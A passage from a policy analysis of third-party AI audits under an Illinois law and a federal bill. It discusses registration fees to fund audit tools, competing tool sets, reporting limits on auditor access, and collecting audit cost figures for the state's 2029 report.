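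Both the Illinois law and the federal bill would charge large developers a registration fee, which could help pay for such tools. The fee in the federal bill may cover only the cost of running the register, so Congress would have to change the bill to let the fee pay for tools. Auditors who share tools would also tend to miss the same problems, and developers would have a single set of tools to train against. A public body could reduce both problems by funding two or three competing sets, though this would save less money.

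Legislators could also stop developers from using cost as an excuse by making access a non-negotiable condition of the audit. The federal bill would require verifiers to report any significant limit on their access. Publishing the developer's reason and its estimate of the cost as well would be better still. For the largest companies, money alone is rarely a convincing reason. A developer that has spent $10 billion on AI over three years has spent about $3.3 billion a year, so even a $5 million audit would add only 0.15% to its annual spending. The risk of a leak and the cost of a delayed release are more serious arguments, and a developer that relies on them can be asked for evidence.

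Illinois could be the first place to collect useful figures on audit costs. The first audits are due in 2028, and by 1 January 2029 the state's emergency management agency must produce a report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. Auditors must already describe their methods, the information they reviewed and the people involved, so also reporting their hours and computing use would take little extra work. Those figures would have to appear in the audit report itself, because the law exempts auditors' working papers from public-records requests.
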